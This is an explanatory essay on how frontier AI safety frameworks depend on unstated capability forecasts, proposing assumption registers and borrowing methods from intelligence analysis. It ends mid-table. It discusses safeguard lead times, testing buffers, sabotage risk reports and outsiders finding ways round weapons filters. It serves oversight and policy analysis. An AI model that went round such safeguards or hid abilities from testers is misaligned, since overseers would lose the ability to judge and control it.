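# Assumption registers for capability forecasts in frontier AI safety frameworks

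## Capability thresholds, forecasts and assumptions

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The frameworks deal with the most severe risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that carry out AI research and so bring on the other risks sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit model evaluator that first proposed such frameworks.

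Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model.

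The threshold does not specify a test score, so people have to decide what "significantly" means. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will settle this.

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, a second judgement follows. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes two thresholds. The "enabling capability threshold" concerns what a model could do without extra safeguards, and the "acceptable training or deployment threshold" concerns whether safeguards have removed enough of the risk. Forecasts matter most for the first, because crossing it creates the need for safeguards.

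### Why an if-then policy needs a forecast

Under an if-then rule, a developer tests each model and adds safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. This works without a forecast only if the developer can add the safeguards almost immediately, which it usually can't. Engineers have to build a filter, testers have to attack it, and security good enough to stop a well-funded thief changes how a whole company works. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as a merit of the if-then structure that it avoids both spending on safeguards too early and adding them too late, but this too depends on being able to add them quickly.

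The lead time is the time needed to build and test the safeguards. Suppose it is 15 months, and a model will cross the threshold in 13. A company that starts work today will be two months late, and one that waits for the test result will be 15 months late. Neither company decided to break the policy, but both in effect broke it by not starting two months ago. In general, if the model will cross the threshold T months from now and the lead time is L months, the last safe time to start is T − L months from now. Anyone who puts off the work is therefore relying on an estimate of T, whether or not they have written it down.

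Because nobody knows T exactly, the useful figure is the probability that a crossing comes within the lead time. If that probability is 30 per cent, a company that starts today has a 30 per cent risk of being late, and the risk grows with each month of waiting. A single best-guess date does not give this probability, because two forecasters can agree that the most likely date is three years away and still disagree widely about the chance of a crossing in the next 15 months.

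The company in the example could keep to its policy by pausing for two months, if the policy includes a halting condition. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. But pausing puts a company at a disadvantage while competitors carry on, and Anthropic, which METR included in both counts, has since narrowed its commitment. Its 2026 policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Halting deployment also leaves the model on the company's own computers, where thieves can try to steal it and staff can still use it, so a halt does little if the worry is that AI will speed up the company's own research.

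Developers have tried to deal with the problem by leaving a margin, so that they act when a model comes near a threshold. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a requirement for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change its models' abilities, saying that the science of testing could not yet support "confident predictions about the precise buffer". This is a fair reason for dropping the number, but both approaches depend on a forecast. A buffer works only if models take longer than the lead time to use it up, and an informal estimate of future ability is itself a forecast, which outsiders may find harder to check.

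### Determinations, forecasts and goals

Company documents often run forecasts together with two other kinds of statement.

A capability determination is a judgement about whether an existing model has crossed a threshold. It can be wrong, and experts can dispute it. In its August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of the combined risk from all its models, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that one of its thresholds requires. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. This disagreement concerns the present or the recent past, and in principle the evidence to settle it already exists.

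A capability forecast is a statement about when a model will cross a threshold, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. Forecasters outside the companies freely make similar statements. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. The milestone resembles one in Anthropic's policy, a model that can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, but the two are not the same, so applying the forecast date to Anthropic's milestone requires a further assumption.

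Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety improvements the company is working towards, says that "AI capabilities will improve rapidly in the coming years." This view may well be right, but it has no threshold, date or probability attached, so almost nothing that happens could show it to be wrong.

A goal sets a date for the company's own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026. This is useful evidence about lead times, but it doesn't indicate when a model will become dangerous enough to need the filters.

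The distinctions are harder to keep in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company will count the threshold as met by either the replacement of its research staff or "dramatic acceleration", which requires it to "observe or expect" double the rate of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, doubling a baseline rate of 9× a year gives 81× (9 × 9), not 18×. It must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Because the wording covers both observing and expecting a doubling, Anthropic can apply it by making either a determination about the present or a forecast.

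In November 2026 Anthropic used the second option. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in a system card (a document on a single model) that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible.

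There is a decent argument for acting on expectation, because much of the evidence lags. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. In this decision, however, it used a forecast but worded the result as a determination. It did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so a reader in 2028 will have no date to check.

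### Assumptions and the register

An assumption is a claim that a forecast depends on but that the forecasters don't show to be true. Lifland and colleagues stated one when they set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Other assumptions are easier to miss, such as that the tests measure what they are meant to measure, or that elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, has succeeded.

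In a hypothetical case, a company's staff forecast in January 2027 that none of its models will cross the biological weapons threshold before January 2029. The safeguards have a lead time of 15 months, so the staff plan to start work on them in October 2027. A model crosses the threshold in February 2028, four months into the work and with eleven months left. What a reviewer can learn from this episode depends on what the staff wrote down. Suppose they had assumed, among other things, that AI tools would not noticeably speed up the company's own research, and that this assumption was the one that failed.

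| Question in 2028 | Bare forecast | Forecast with recorded assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| How far out was the date? | At least eleven months | At least eleven months |
| What went wrong? | Nobody can say with confidence | AI tools sped up research, contrary to a written assumption |
| Was there a warning? | Nobody had agreed what would count as one | The agreed warning sign appeared in mid-2027, before work began |
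| Which other forecasts need redoing? | Perhaps all of them | Those that share the assumption, such as the one for cyberattacks |

The record will not always show why a forecast was wrong. If every written assumption held and the date was still badly wrong, either the forecasters relied on an assumption they never noticed, or an outcome they had rightly thought unlikely happened. Reviewers can still rule out the failure of a listed assumption as the cause. If the forecast was recorded without its assumptions, they have to rely on people's memories of what they thought at the time, and people tend to remember their past views as more accurate than they were.

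No one can write down everything a forecast depends on, so the list should be limited to load-bearing assumptions, which are those whose failure would change the forecast enough to change a decision. For the company above, the decision in January 2027 is whether to start building the safeguards now. An assumption whose failure would bring the crossing forward from 24 months to 20 would not change that decision, because five months of slack would remain, but one whose failure would bring it forward to 13 months would change it. If the safeguards took only three months to build, neither assumption would matter yet, so whether an assumption is load-bearing depends partly on the safeguard.

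In one *Assumptions and caveats log*, last updated in 2021, UK government analysts rate each assumption red, amber or green for its quality and again for its effect on the results. The rating for effect is similar to "load-bearing", but it covers only the effect on the analysis's output, which can change considerably without anyone needing to act differently.

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that would show that an assumption is failing. For the assumption about research speed, it might be the share of research tasks that AI completes without human help. A signpost's timing matters as much as its accuracy. If the lead time is 15 months, a signpost that appears four months before the threshold is crossed will help explain the failure but will come too late to prevent it.

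An assumption register combines these pieces in a dated list of the assumptions behind a forecast, each with its evidence, owner, warning sign and review date. The term comes from project management and government modelling and is not established in AI policy. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on sound analysis, defines an assumptions log as "a register of assumptions" that an appropriate group or stakeholder has signed off. Each entry describes the assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. A register for capability forecasts also needs warning signs and review dates, because the forecast stays in use while the models keep changing. The components are familiar elsewhere. Intelligence analysts use a routine called the key assumptions check, and the EU's Code of Practice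 for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to state the assumptions behind their estimates of when models will reach new risk tiers.

### Four tests

Four questions allow a reader to judge how well a company handles its forecasts, or how much a regulator asks of it:

1. Has the company stated a forecast, with a date or a probability, for a particular threshold?
2. Has it named the assumptions behind the forecast?
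3. Has it given a signpost and a review date?
4. Has it compared the outcome with the forecast and published the result?

The order of the questions matters because a company that has stated no forecast has nothing to compare with the outcome. By Zinner's account, Anthropic's November declaration fails the first question. Anthropic's goal for testing its weapons filters is not a capability forecast, so the questions don't apply to it, but it would have done rather well on them. Anthropic gave a target date, described its confidence as moderate, and explained that success depended on carrying out a particular technical approach well. It later published the completion date alongside the target.

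## Finding the forecasts a safety framework relies on

Some forecasts in a safety framework are stated outright, and searching for "expect", "likely" and "foreseeable" turns up most of these. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its requirements for the next tier of dangerous models "may become relevant in the next year or two". In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind expects any speed-up in AI research to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model on its own. It gives this as one reason against recommending the costliest security for models that speed up research. That reason would no longer hold if a thief could get most of the benefit from the model alone.

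Most of the forecasts are implicit in rules, so a word search won't find them. A reader can find one by asking what would have to happen, and by when, for a rule to fail even though everyone followed it. The forecast is that this won't happen. For example, a company that tests its models every six months will miss a model that is clearly below a threshold in January and over it by May. The rule therefore depends on a forecast that no model will go from clearly below the threshold to above it within six months. This forecast already specifies a threshold and a period, so it only needs a probability.

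Recording that a rule depends on a forecast is fairer than recording that the company believes it. Companies choose intervals for various practical reasons, and perhaps nobody there has thought about the forecast. Some rules also have a fallback, such as a promise to pause, which makes the forecast matter less.

Old versions of a framework are worth keeping because changelogs often explain numbers that the policy itself doesn't. On a page updated on 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as its newest. As of July, version 3.1, from April 2026, was at the top of the version list on Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

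### Testing intervals and safety buffers

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined two testing intervals with a safety buffer. The company would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a method that makes training twice as efficient doubles the effective compute of the same hardware. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a finished model more capable without a new large training run.

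Anthropic also aimed to have its tests trigger early, at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of ability that worried it. This buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. A model that falls just short of triggering the tests may have almost four times as much effective compute by the next round, which leaves it room to grow by another 1.5× (6 ÷ 4) while the testers work. With a buffer of only 4×, it could have reached the dangerous level by the time they started.

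Each number in the policy carried its own assumption:

| Number | What it set | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 4× effective compute | How much a model could grow between tests | Dangerous abilities rise fairly smoothly with scale, without a leap that clears the whole buffer |
| 6× effective compute | How far below the danger level the tests should trigger | Testers can work out how much more scale separates a given test result from a dangerous ability |
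| 3 months | The longest gap between tests | Three months of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools will not use up the buffer |
| 1% of training cost | How much further work on a model counted when judging what it could do | A thief or misuser would not get much more out of the model by spending more |

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, which showed that the assumption behind the 6× buffer had failed. The company conceded that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal for the time being, because abilities were improving more smoothly with scale than they might later, but said quantitative predictions could become necessary.

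Smooth improvement is a separate assumption, and it suits a register because it is specific enough to test. A sharp jump in dangerous abilities between two models of similar scale would be evidence against it. The review did not include a signpost of this kind.

Anthropic changed the three-month interval for a different reason. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and the delay had given staff time to improve their elicitation. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company therefore lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and kept the fourfold trigger. This is sensible, since a thorough test twice a year may well catch more than a hasty one every quarter, but the decision was not based on how fast models were improving. The rule now depended on the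 assumption that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and tools would be harmless, and Anthropic had offered no evidence for it.

Anthropic partly made up for this by asking for forecasts explicitly. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, at each full round of testing staff had to estimate informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round began. The company called these open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them. Staff also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of enhancing it. This phrase also relies on a forecast, because an advance is surprising only relative to the progress people expect. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that estimating such future effects was very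 difficult.

Under the 2023 policy, staff were also to forecast the new model's abilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were internal documents meant for executives and the board, but a reader can still list them as forecasts that ought to exist and mark their contents as unpublished.

A buffer measured in effective compute can be converted to months to compare it with a lead time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of B lasts 12 × ln B ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses growth of 9× a year as an illustration. At that rate, a 6× buffer lasts just under ten months. If effective compute grows twice as fast, by 9× every six months or 81× a year, the same buffer lasts just under five. The hypothetical company whose safeguards take 15 months would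 need a buffer of about 16× at the slower rate and 243× at the faster one.

Anthropic's 2023 buffer only had to cover the time needed for testing, because the company had also committed to pausing training until the safeguards were ready. Without a firm commitment to pause, a buffer has to cover the whole lead time for the safeguards. Anthropic's commitment now applies only in certain circumstances. A reader who finds a buffer in a framework should therefore check the rest of the document for the conditions under which the developer would pause.

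### Early-warning tests

An early-warning test checks for an ability that models are likely to gain before they become dangerous. Google DeepMind has the most developed version. Its framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", and places an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

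The alert relies on two separate assumptions. The first is that a model will trip it before it can do the dangerous thing. This can fail if the test measures the wrong skill or if poor elicitation hides a skill the model has. The second is that the time between those two points will be long enough for the company to act. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who study AI evaluations, express a similar requirement as a gap in computing power.

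The alert threshold has to leave the company enough time to build its safeguards. In the worst case, a model reaches the threshold the day after a test, and the company finds out only at the next one. If the tests are I months apart and the safeguards take L months to build, the threshold has to be set so that a model reaches it at least I + L months before the danger. A company that tests every six months and needs 15 months to build its safeguards would need 21 months.

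Google DeepMind sets an easier target. It designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, which accounts for I but not L. With assessments every six months, an alert threshold set six months before the critical level would ensure a test before the model reached that level, but the company would then have at most six months to do 15 months' work.

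Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. The company assesses later versions when they have gained abilities that might undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may test more often, but the framework doesn't set an interval in months. Because the commitment depends on releases, anyone estimating the interval has to forecast the company's release schedule as well as its models' abilities.

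Google DeepMind also writes that it may settle on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level in question, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. This is reasonable for threats nobody has yet seen, but it leaves some of the work until the end of the warning period, when there is least time for it. If the concern is misuse by customers, the company can hold back a release while it catches up, so a late warning may do little more than delay the release, but holding back a release does not protect the model from theft.

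The framework also includes a partial signpost. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if models improve so fast that the existing buffer looks too small, but it doesn't specify how fast that would be. It may also reset an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. They may be right, since models will sometimes reach a cautious threshold well before they are dangerous. Still, each new threshold implies a new forecast of how much warning the company will get, and that forecast belongs in the register as a new entry alongside the old one.

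An Anthropic example from 2025 shows why the gap between a checkpoint and a threshold is harder to judge than their order. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model had not reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The assumption about order was solid, because the lower threshold was the ability to replace a junior researcher, and a model that cannot do an afternoon's programming is not going to do that. But once a model passed the checkpoint, it could no longer be used to rule out either threshold, and it didn't measure how far the model still was from them.

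By February 2026 that distance was hard to establish. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

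### Thresholds measured against a trend

Some thresholds include a forecast in their definition. Google DeepMind's framework includes a critical level for models that people have used to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". To apply this definition, someone has to decide which years set the historical rate and how much faster counts as "substantially". Under this wording, a model reaches the level only after progress has accelerated, so any advance notice must come from the alert threshold.

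Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The three-generation minimum keeps a single lucky jump from raising the threshold.

Because progress compounds, two years at a baseline of b× a year amount to b×b, or b², and the threshold requires that much progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3× and algorithmic efficiency improves 3×, so the baseline is 9× and the threshold is 81×. A small disagreement about the baseline therefore becomes a larger one about the threshold.

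Suppose, then, that a company measures progress of 40× in a year. Its fastest past rate was 6×, which everyone accepts, so doubling that rate takes 36×. What remains open is the rate it would have expected without AI:

| Expected rate without AI | Progress needed to double it | Progress needed to double the fastest past rate | Does 40× meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 9× | 36× | Yes |
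| 6× a year | 36× | 36× | Yes |
| 9× a year | 81× | 36× | No |

The models are the same in every row. Whether the company has crossed this part of the threshold or fallen well short of it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI researchers. The dividing line is the square root of 40, about 6.3. Two staff members who estimated the expected rate at 6.2× and 6.5× would reach opposite conclusions, and measuring the models could not show which of them was right.

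The expected rate of progress can raise the threshold but cannot lower it below the level set by past progress. A company may have good reasons to expect faster progress, such as a large order of new chips, and each increase in the expected rate makes the threshold harder to meet. It may also have a worse reason, which is to avoid the extra obligations that come with meeting the threshold. The February 2026 version of the policy had used progress between 2018 and 2024 as its baseline, which at least stayed the same from year to year.

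Estimating the past rate also takes judgement. AI tools became useful to researchers gradually, so there is no obvious last generation built without significant help from them. Counting a later, faster generation as unaided would raise the estimated past rate, and the threshold with it.

The two baselines together contain one more forecast, which Anthropic's July 2026 changelog revealed. The company considered a case where AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stayed constant or fell, and decided that this would not meet the threshold. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 3× a year, and AI tools raise it to 9×, which is also the fastest past rate. AI has then doubled the rate against the expected baseline (3 × 3 = 9), but doubling the past rate would take 81× a year (9 × 9 = 81).

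Anthropic's reason is that the trend might then continue, as long as whatever was slowing other progress kept offsetting AI's contribution. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the offset will last, which it might not. If a chip shortage was slowing progress, for instance, and the shortage ended, progress could speed up abruptly at a company that had until then correctly reported itself below the threshold. Chip supply would be a decent signpost for this assumption.

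The baseline also makes public statements about speed hard to compare. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both can be true because their baselines differ, and neither comparison matches the pair in the policy.

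Outsiders have little chance of redoing the calculation. METR had access to extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it could disagree about the rate.

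Anthropic makes a further forecast when it counts a doubling that it expects but has not observed, as it did in its November declaration. It is then comparing a future rate of progress with the rate without AI, which cannot be observed because AI is already helping. In the previous amendment, as Zinner records, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A register would need separate entries for the progress expected from future models and for the baseline without AI.

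### A checklist for any framework

1. Get the current version, the earlier versions and the changelog, and note the dates.
2. Search for "expect", "likely", "foreseeable" and "imminent". Copy out any sentence that bears on when a model will cross a threshold or on how strong the safeguards need to be.
3. For each testing interval, write: "No model will go from clearly below this threshold to above it within this interval." If the company tests when it releases a model, estimate the interval from its past releases.
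4. Convert each safety buffer into months at a stated rate of growth, then again at double that rate. Compare the results with the lead time, or with the time needed for testing if there is a firm promise to pause.
5. For each early-warning test, write down which ability should come first and why. Then check whether the expected gap is longer than the testing interval and the lead time added together.
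6. For each threshold based on a trend, write down the baseline, the years it covers and who chose it. Rework the sum with a baseline slightly higher and slightly lower, and see whether the answer changes.
7. Where a number has changed between versions, find the stated reason. If it has nothing to do with how fast models are improving, mark the new forecast as unsupported.
8. Where the company gives no date, probability, growth rate or lead time, write "not stated". Don't fill the gap with a guess and then attribute the guess to the company.

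## Drawing out hidden assumptions with methods from intelligence analysis

After writing out a forecast from a framework, a reader next has to find the assumptions behind it. The forecasters are often little help in this, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. Intelligence analysts have worked on this problem for decades. Like AI companies, they forecast events with few precedents from incomplete evidence, and officials have to act on the forecasts before anyone knows whether they were right. US agencies now train analysts in "structured analytic techniques", set routines for laying out an argument so that others can inspect it.

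Intelligence analysts often study foreign governments that hide their plans, whereas an AI company has access to its own model and can test it repeatedly. But the company is making forecasts about its own product, and a reassuring forecast saves it money.

### The key assumptions check

The simplest of these routines for present purposes is the key assumptions check, one of twelve techniques that the CIA published in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a 45-page manual. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, analysts take four steps:

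1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the premises that must be true, and consider what information would undermine them.

Unstated premises are hard to identify, but another technique in the manual, "what if?" analysis, can help. Analysts suppose that the unexpected event has already happened and explain how it came about. People who can't say what their forecast depends on can often tell a plausible story about how it failed, and each step in the story points to a premise.

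The summary lists questions for challenging assumptions. One that is particularly useful for AI is whether the assumption could have been true in the past but less so now. An assumption about what models can't do may be well founded when someone tests it but out of date two releases later.

The CIA's worked example is the hunt for a sniper around Washington in 2002. Investigators first looked for a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. A check would have split this profile into parts and rated each one. The sniper was highly likely, though not certain, to be male and acting alone. Military training was possible, but the evidence was too thin to exclude suspects without it. A credible witness had seen a white van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 of them. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice.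 The CIA knew the answer when it wrote the example, so it isn't evidence that a check would have caught him sooner, but it does show how a profile made of plausible parts can seem more certain than any one of them.

A key assumptions check works best at the start of a project, before people have a position to defend, but analysts can also run one before they finalise a judgement. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a version by Sarah Beebe and Randolph Pherson, who write about analytic methods, in which the group includes outsiders and sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. At an AI company, an outsider might be a security engineer who has never worked on the tests.

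Language models can help list assumptions. In 2025 Scott Roberts had GPT-4 extract the assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers, and it returned about 30 of varying quality. Roberts had to feed it the report in pieces, and it often missed evidence that appeared in another piece. Newer models can read a whole safety framework at once, which should fix that problem. An outsider still can't use them to find out what the company's staff took for granted and never wrote down.

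### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles. They concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme.

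The Senate intelligence committee reported on the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission did so in 2005. The Senate committee found that most of the major judgements were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (later quoted by RAND).

The estimate depended on the assumption that Iraq had never given up its weapons programmes. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* later listed this among historic assumptions that nobody had properly challenged, along with the 1941 belief that Japan would avoid all-out war. The assumption about Iraq had been a reasonable starting point, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and after the 1991 war its nuclear programme had proved more advanced than analysts had thought. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little fresh information and relied on the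 assumption instead.

Both inquiries described how analysts then read the evidence in light of the assumption. They took ambiguous reports as confirmation, and when they found nothing, they attributed it to Iraqi concealment rather than counting it against the assumption. For example, they took tanker trucks at Iraqi depots as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The trucks also had innocent uses, and activity may have seemed to increase only because satellites were photographing the depots more often.

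The Senate committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. An inference from the trucks could then become a firm statement about stockpiles. The committee found that the agencies had not used their formal routines for challenging a shared view. Readers could not easily correct for this because, according to the commission, the agencies had failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions and how much on good evidence.

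In dissents included in the estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. No agency entered a similar dissent on whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons.

Even after an assumptions check, a careful analyst in 2002 could still have thought, given Iraq's record, that the country was more likely than not to have chemical weapons. But the analysts would have struggled with the last step, naming information that would undermine the assumption, because they treated both finding weapons and failing to find them as evidence for it. That difficulty would have been good reason to state the judgement with much less confidence.

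AI companies can make a similar mistake with test results. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. If staff assume their elicitation works and treat every low score as proof that the model is safe, no low score will make them doubt the elicitation. They need another kind of evidence, such as a result from outside testers who used different methods on the same model.

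*A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is a companion to the CIA's manual. It does not include a key assumptions check, probably because it was meant to repeat the CIA's techniques only where DIA used or interpreted them differently. It begins instead with the question the analyst has to answer. Its example of a badly stated question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which presupposes the solution. "Which safeguards will we need when the model crosses the threshold in 2029?" has a similar fault, since anyone who tries to answer it has already accepted the date.

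DIA also told analysts to evaluate the source, the information and its relevance to the question separately. A good source can pass on poor information, as when an excellent test team reports a result from a version of the model without its latest tools. It told them to record each evaluation and periodically review the quality of the information, to stop "assumptions or weak judgments from becoming fact over time". In an AI company, an assumption could come to be treated as fact when a risk report cites the previous report's conclusion without its caveats.

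### Linchpins and Directive 203

Some CIA managers had pressed analysts to spell out their assumptions well before the Iraq estimate. In the 1990s Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis, promoted a method called linchpin analysis. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher, described it in his introduction to a book by the CIA's Richards Heuer, reprinted in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). MacEachin renamed the "key variables" in an argument "drivers" and called the assumptions about them "linchpins", because many CIA officers disliked academic terms. He also set up workshops on the method and had the agency track how well analysts met its standards.

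Separating drivers from linchpins helps to locate a disagreement. In a forecast of AI progress, one driver might be the computing power that a company uses for training, and the linchpin might be the assumption that this computing power will triple in the coming year. Two forecasters can agree that computing power matters but disagree about how fast it will grow. If they refer only to "continued scaling", they may not notice that they disagree.

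In his foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), MacEachin asked readers to consider how often, in past failures, a wrong premise had come from the analysts' own model of the situation even though available information cast doubt on it. He did not give a count. This matters because the usual remedy after a failure is to hire more experts, who may share the same model.

MacEachin's term survives in the rules for all US intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, most recently to require annual training for analysts. Under the current text, analysts must clearly distinguish three kinds of statement. In a company's report on a model, they might look like this:

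| Kind of statement | ODNI's definition, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying information | The reporting and data used in the analysis | The model answered 40 per cent of the virology questions correctly |
| Assumption | A supposition "used to frame or support an argument" | A model able to help make a weapon would have scored higher |
| Judgement | A conclusion drawn from the information, analysis and assumptions | The model is below the threshold |

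Many reports would give the first and third of these statements and leave out the one in the middle, which connects them.

Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, but they need not list every assumption. They should explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong and, "as appropriate", name indicators that would change the judgement. They should also say how a judgement differs from earlier published ones.

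ODNI prescribes fixed terms for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20 per cent, and "almost no chance" 1 to 5 per cent. AI companies would benefit from using fixed terms too. If a company wrote that a model was "unlikely" to cross a threshold within the lead time, and meant it in ODNI's sense, the chance of the model crossing it before safeguards were in place could be as high as 45 per cent.

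Judged by the four questions for handling forecasts, the directive is strong on naming assumptions but weaker on following up on them. It leaves indicators to the analyst's discretion and does not require a review date for each assumption.

### Planning for an assumption to fail

RAND developed a method that starts with a plan instead of a judgement. James Dewar describes it in RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar explains that the method is meant to make planners face the uncertainties honestly and is not driven by how likely the plan is to succeed.

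Planners list the assumptions behind the plan, then look for those that are load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false within the period the plan covers. Mind Tools, a management training company, gives the example of a plan that depends on a specific date, an assumption that can be very vulnerable.

When a plan depends on an assumption that could plausibly fail, planners choose signposts to monitor it. They then choose shaping actions, which are meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

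The hypothetical company from earlier shows how this works. It forecast no crossing before January 2029 and planned to start its 15 months of safeguards work in October 2027.

| Assumption in the plan | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
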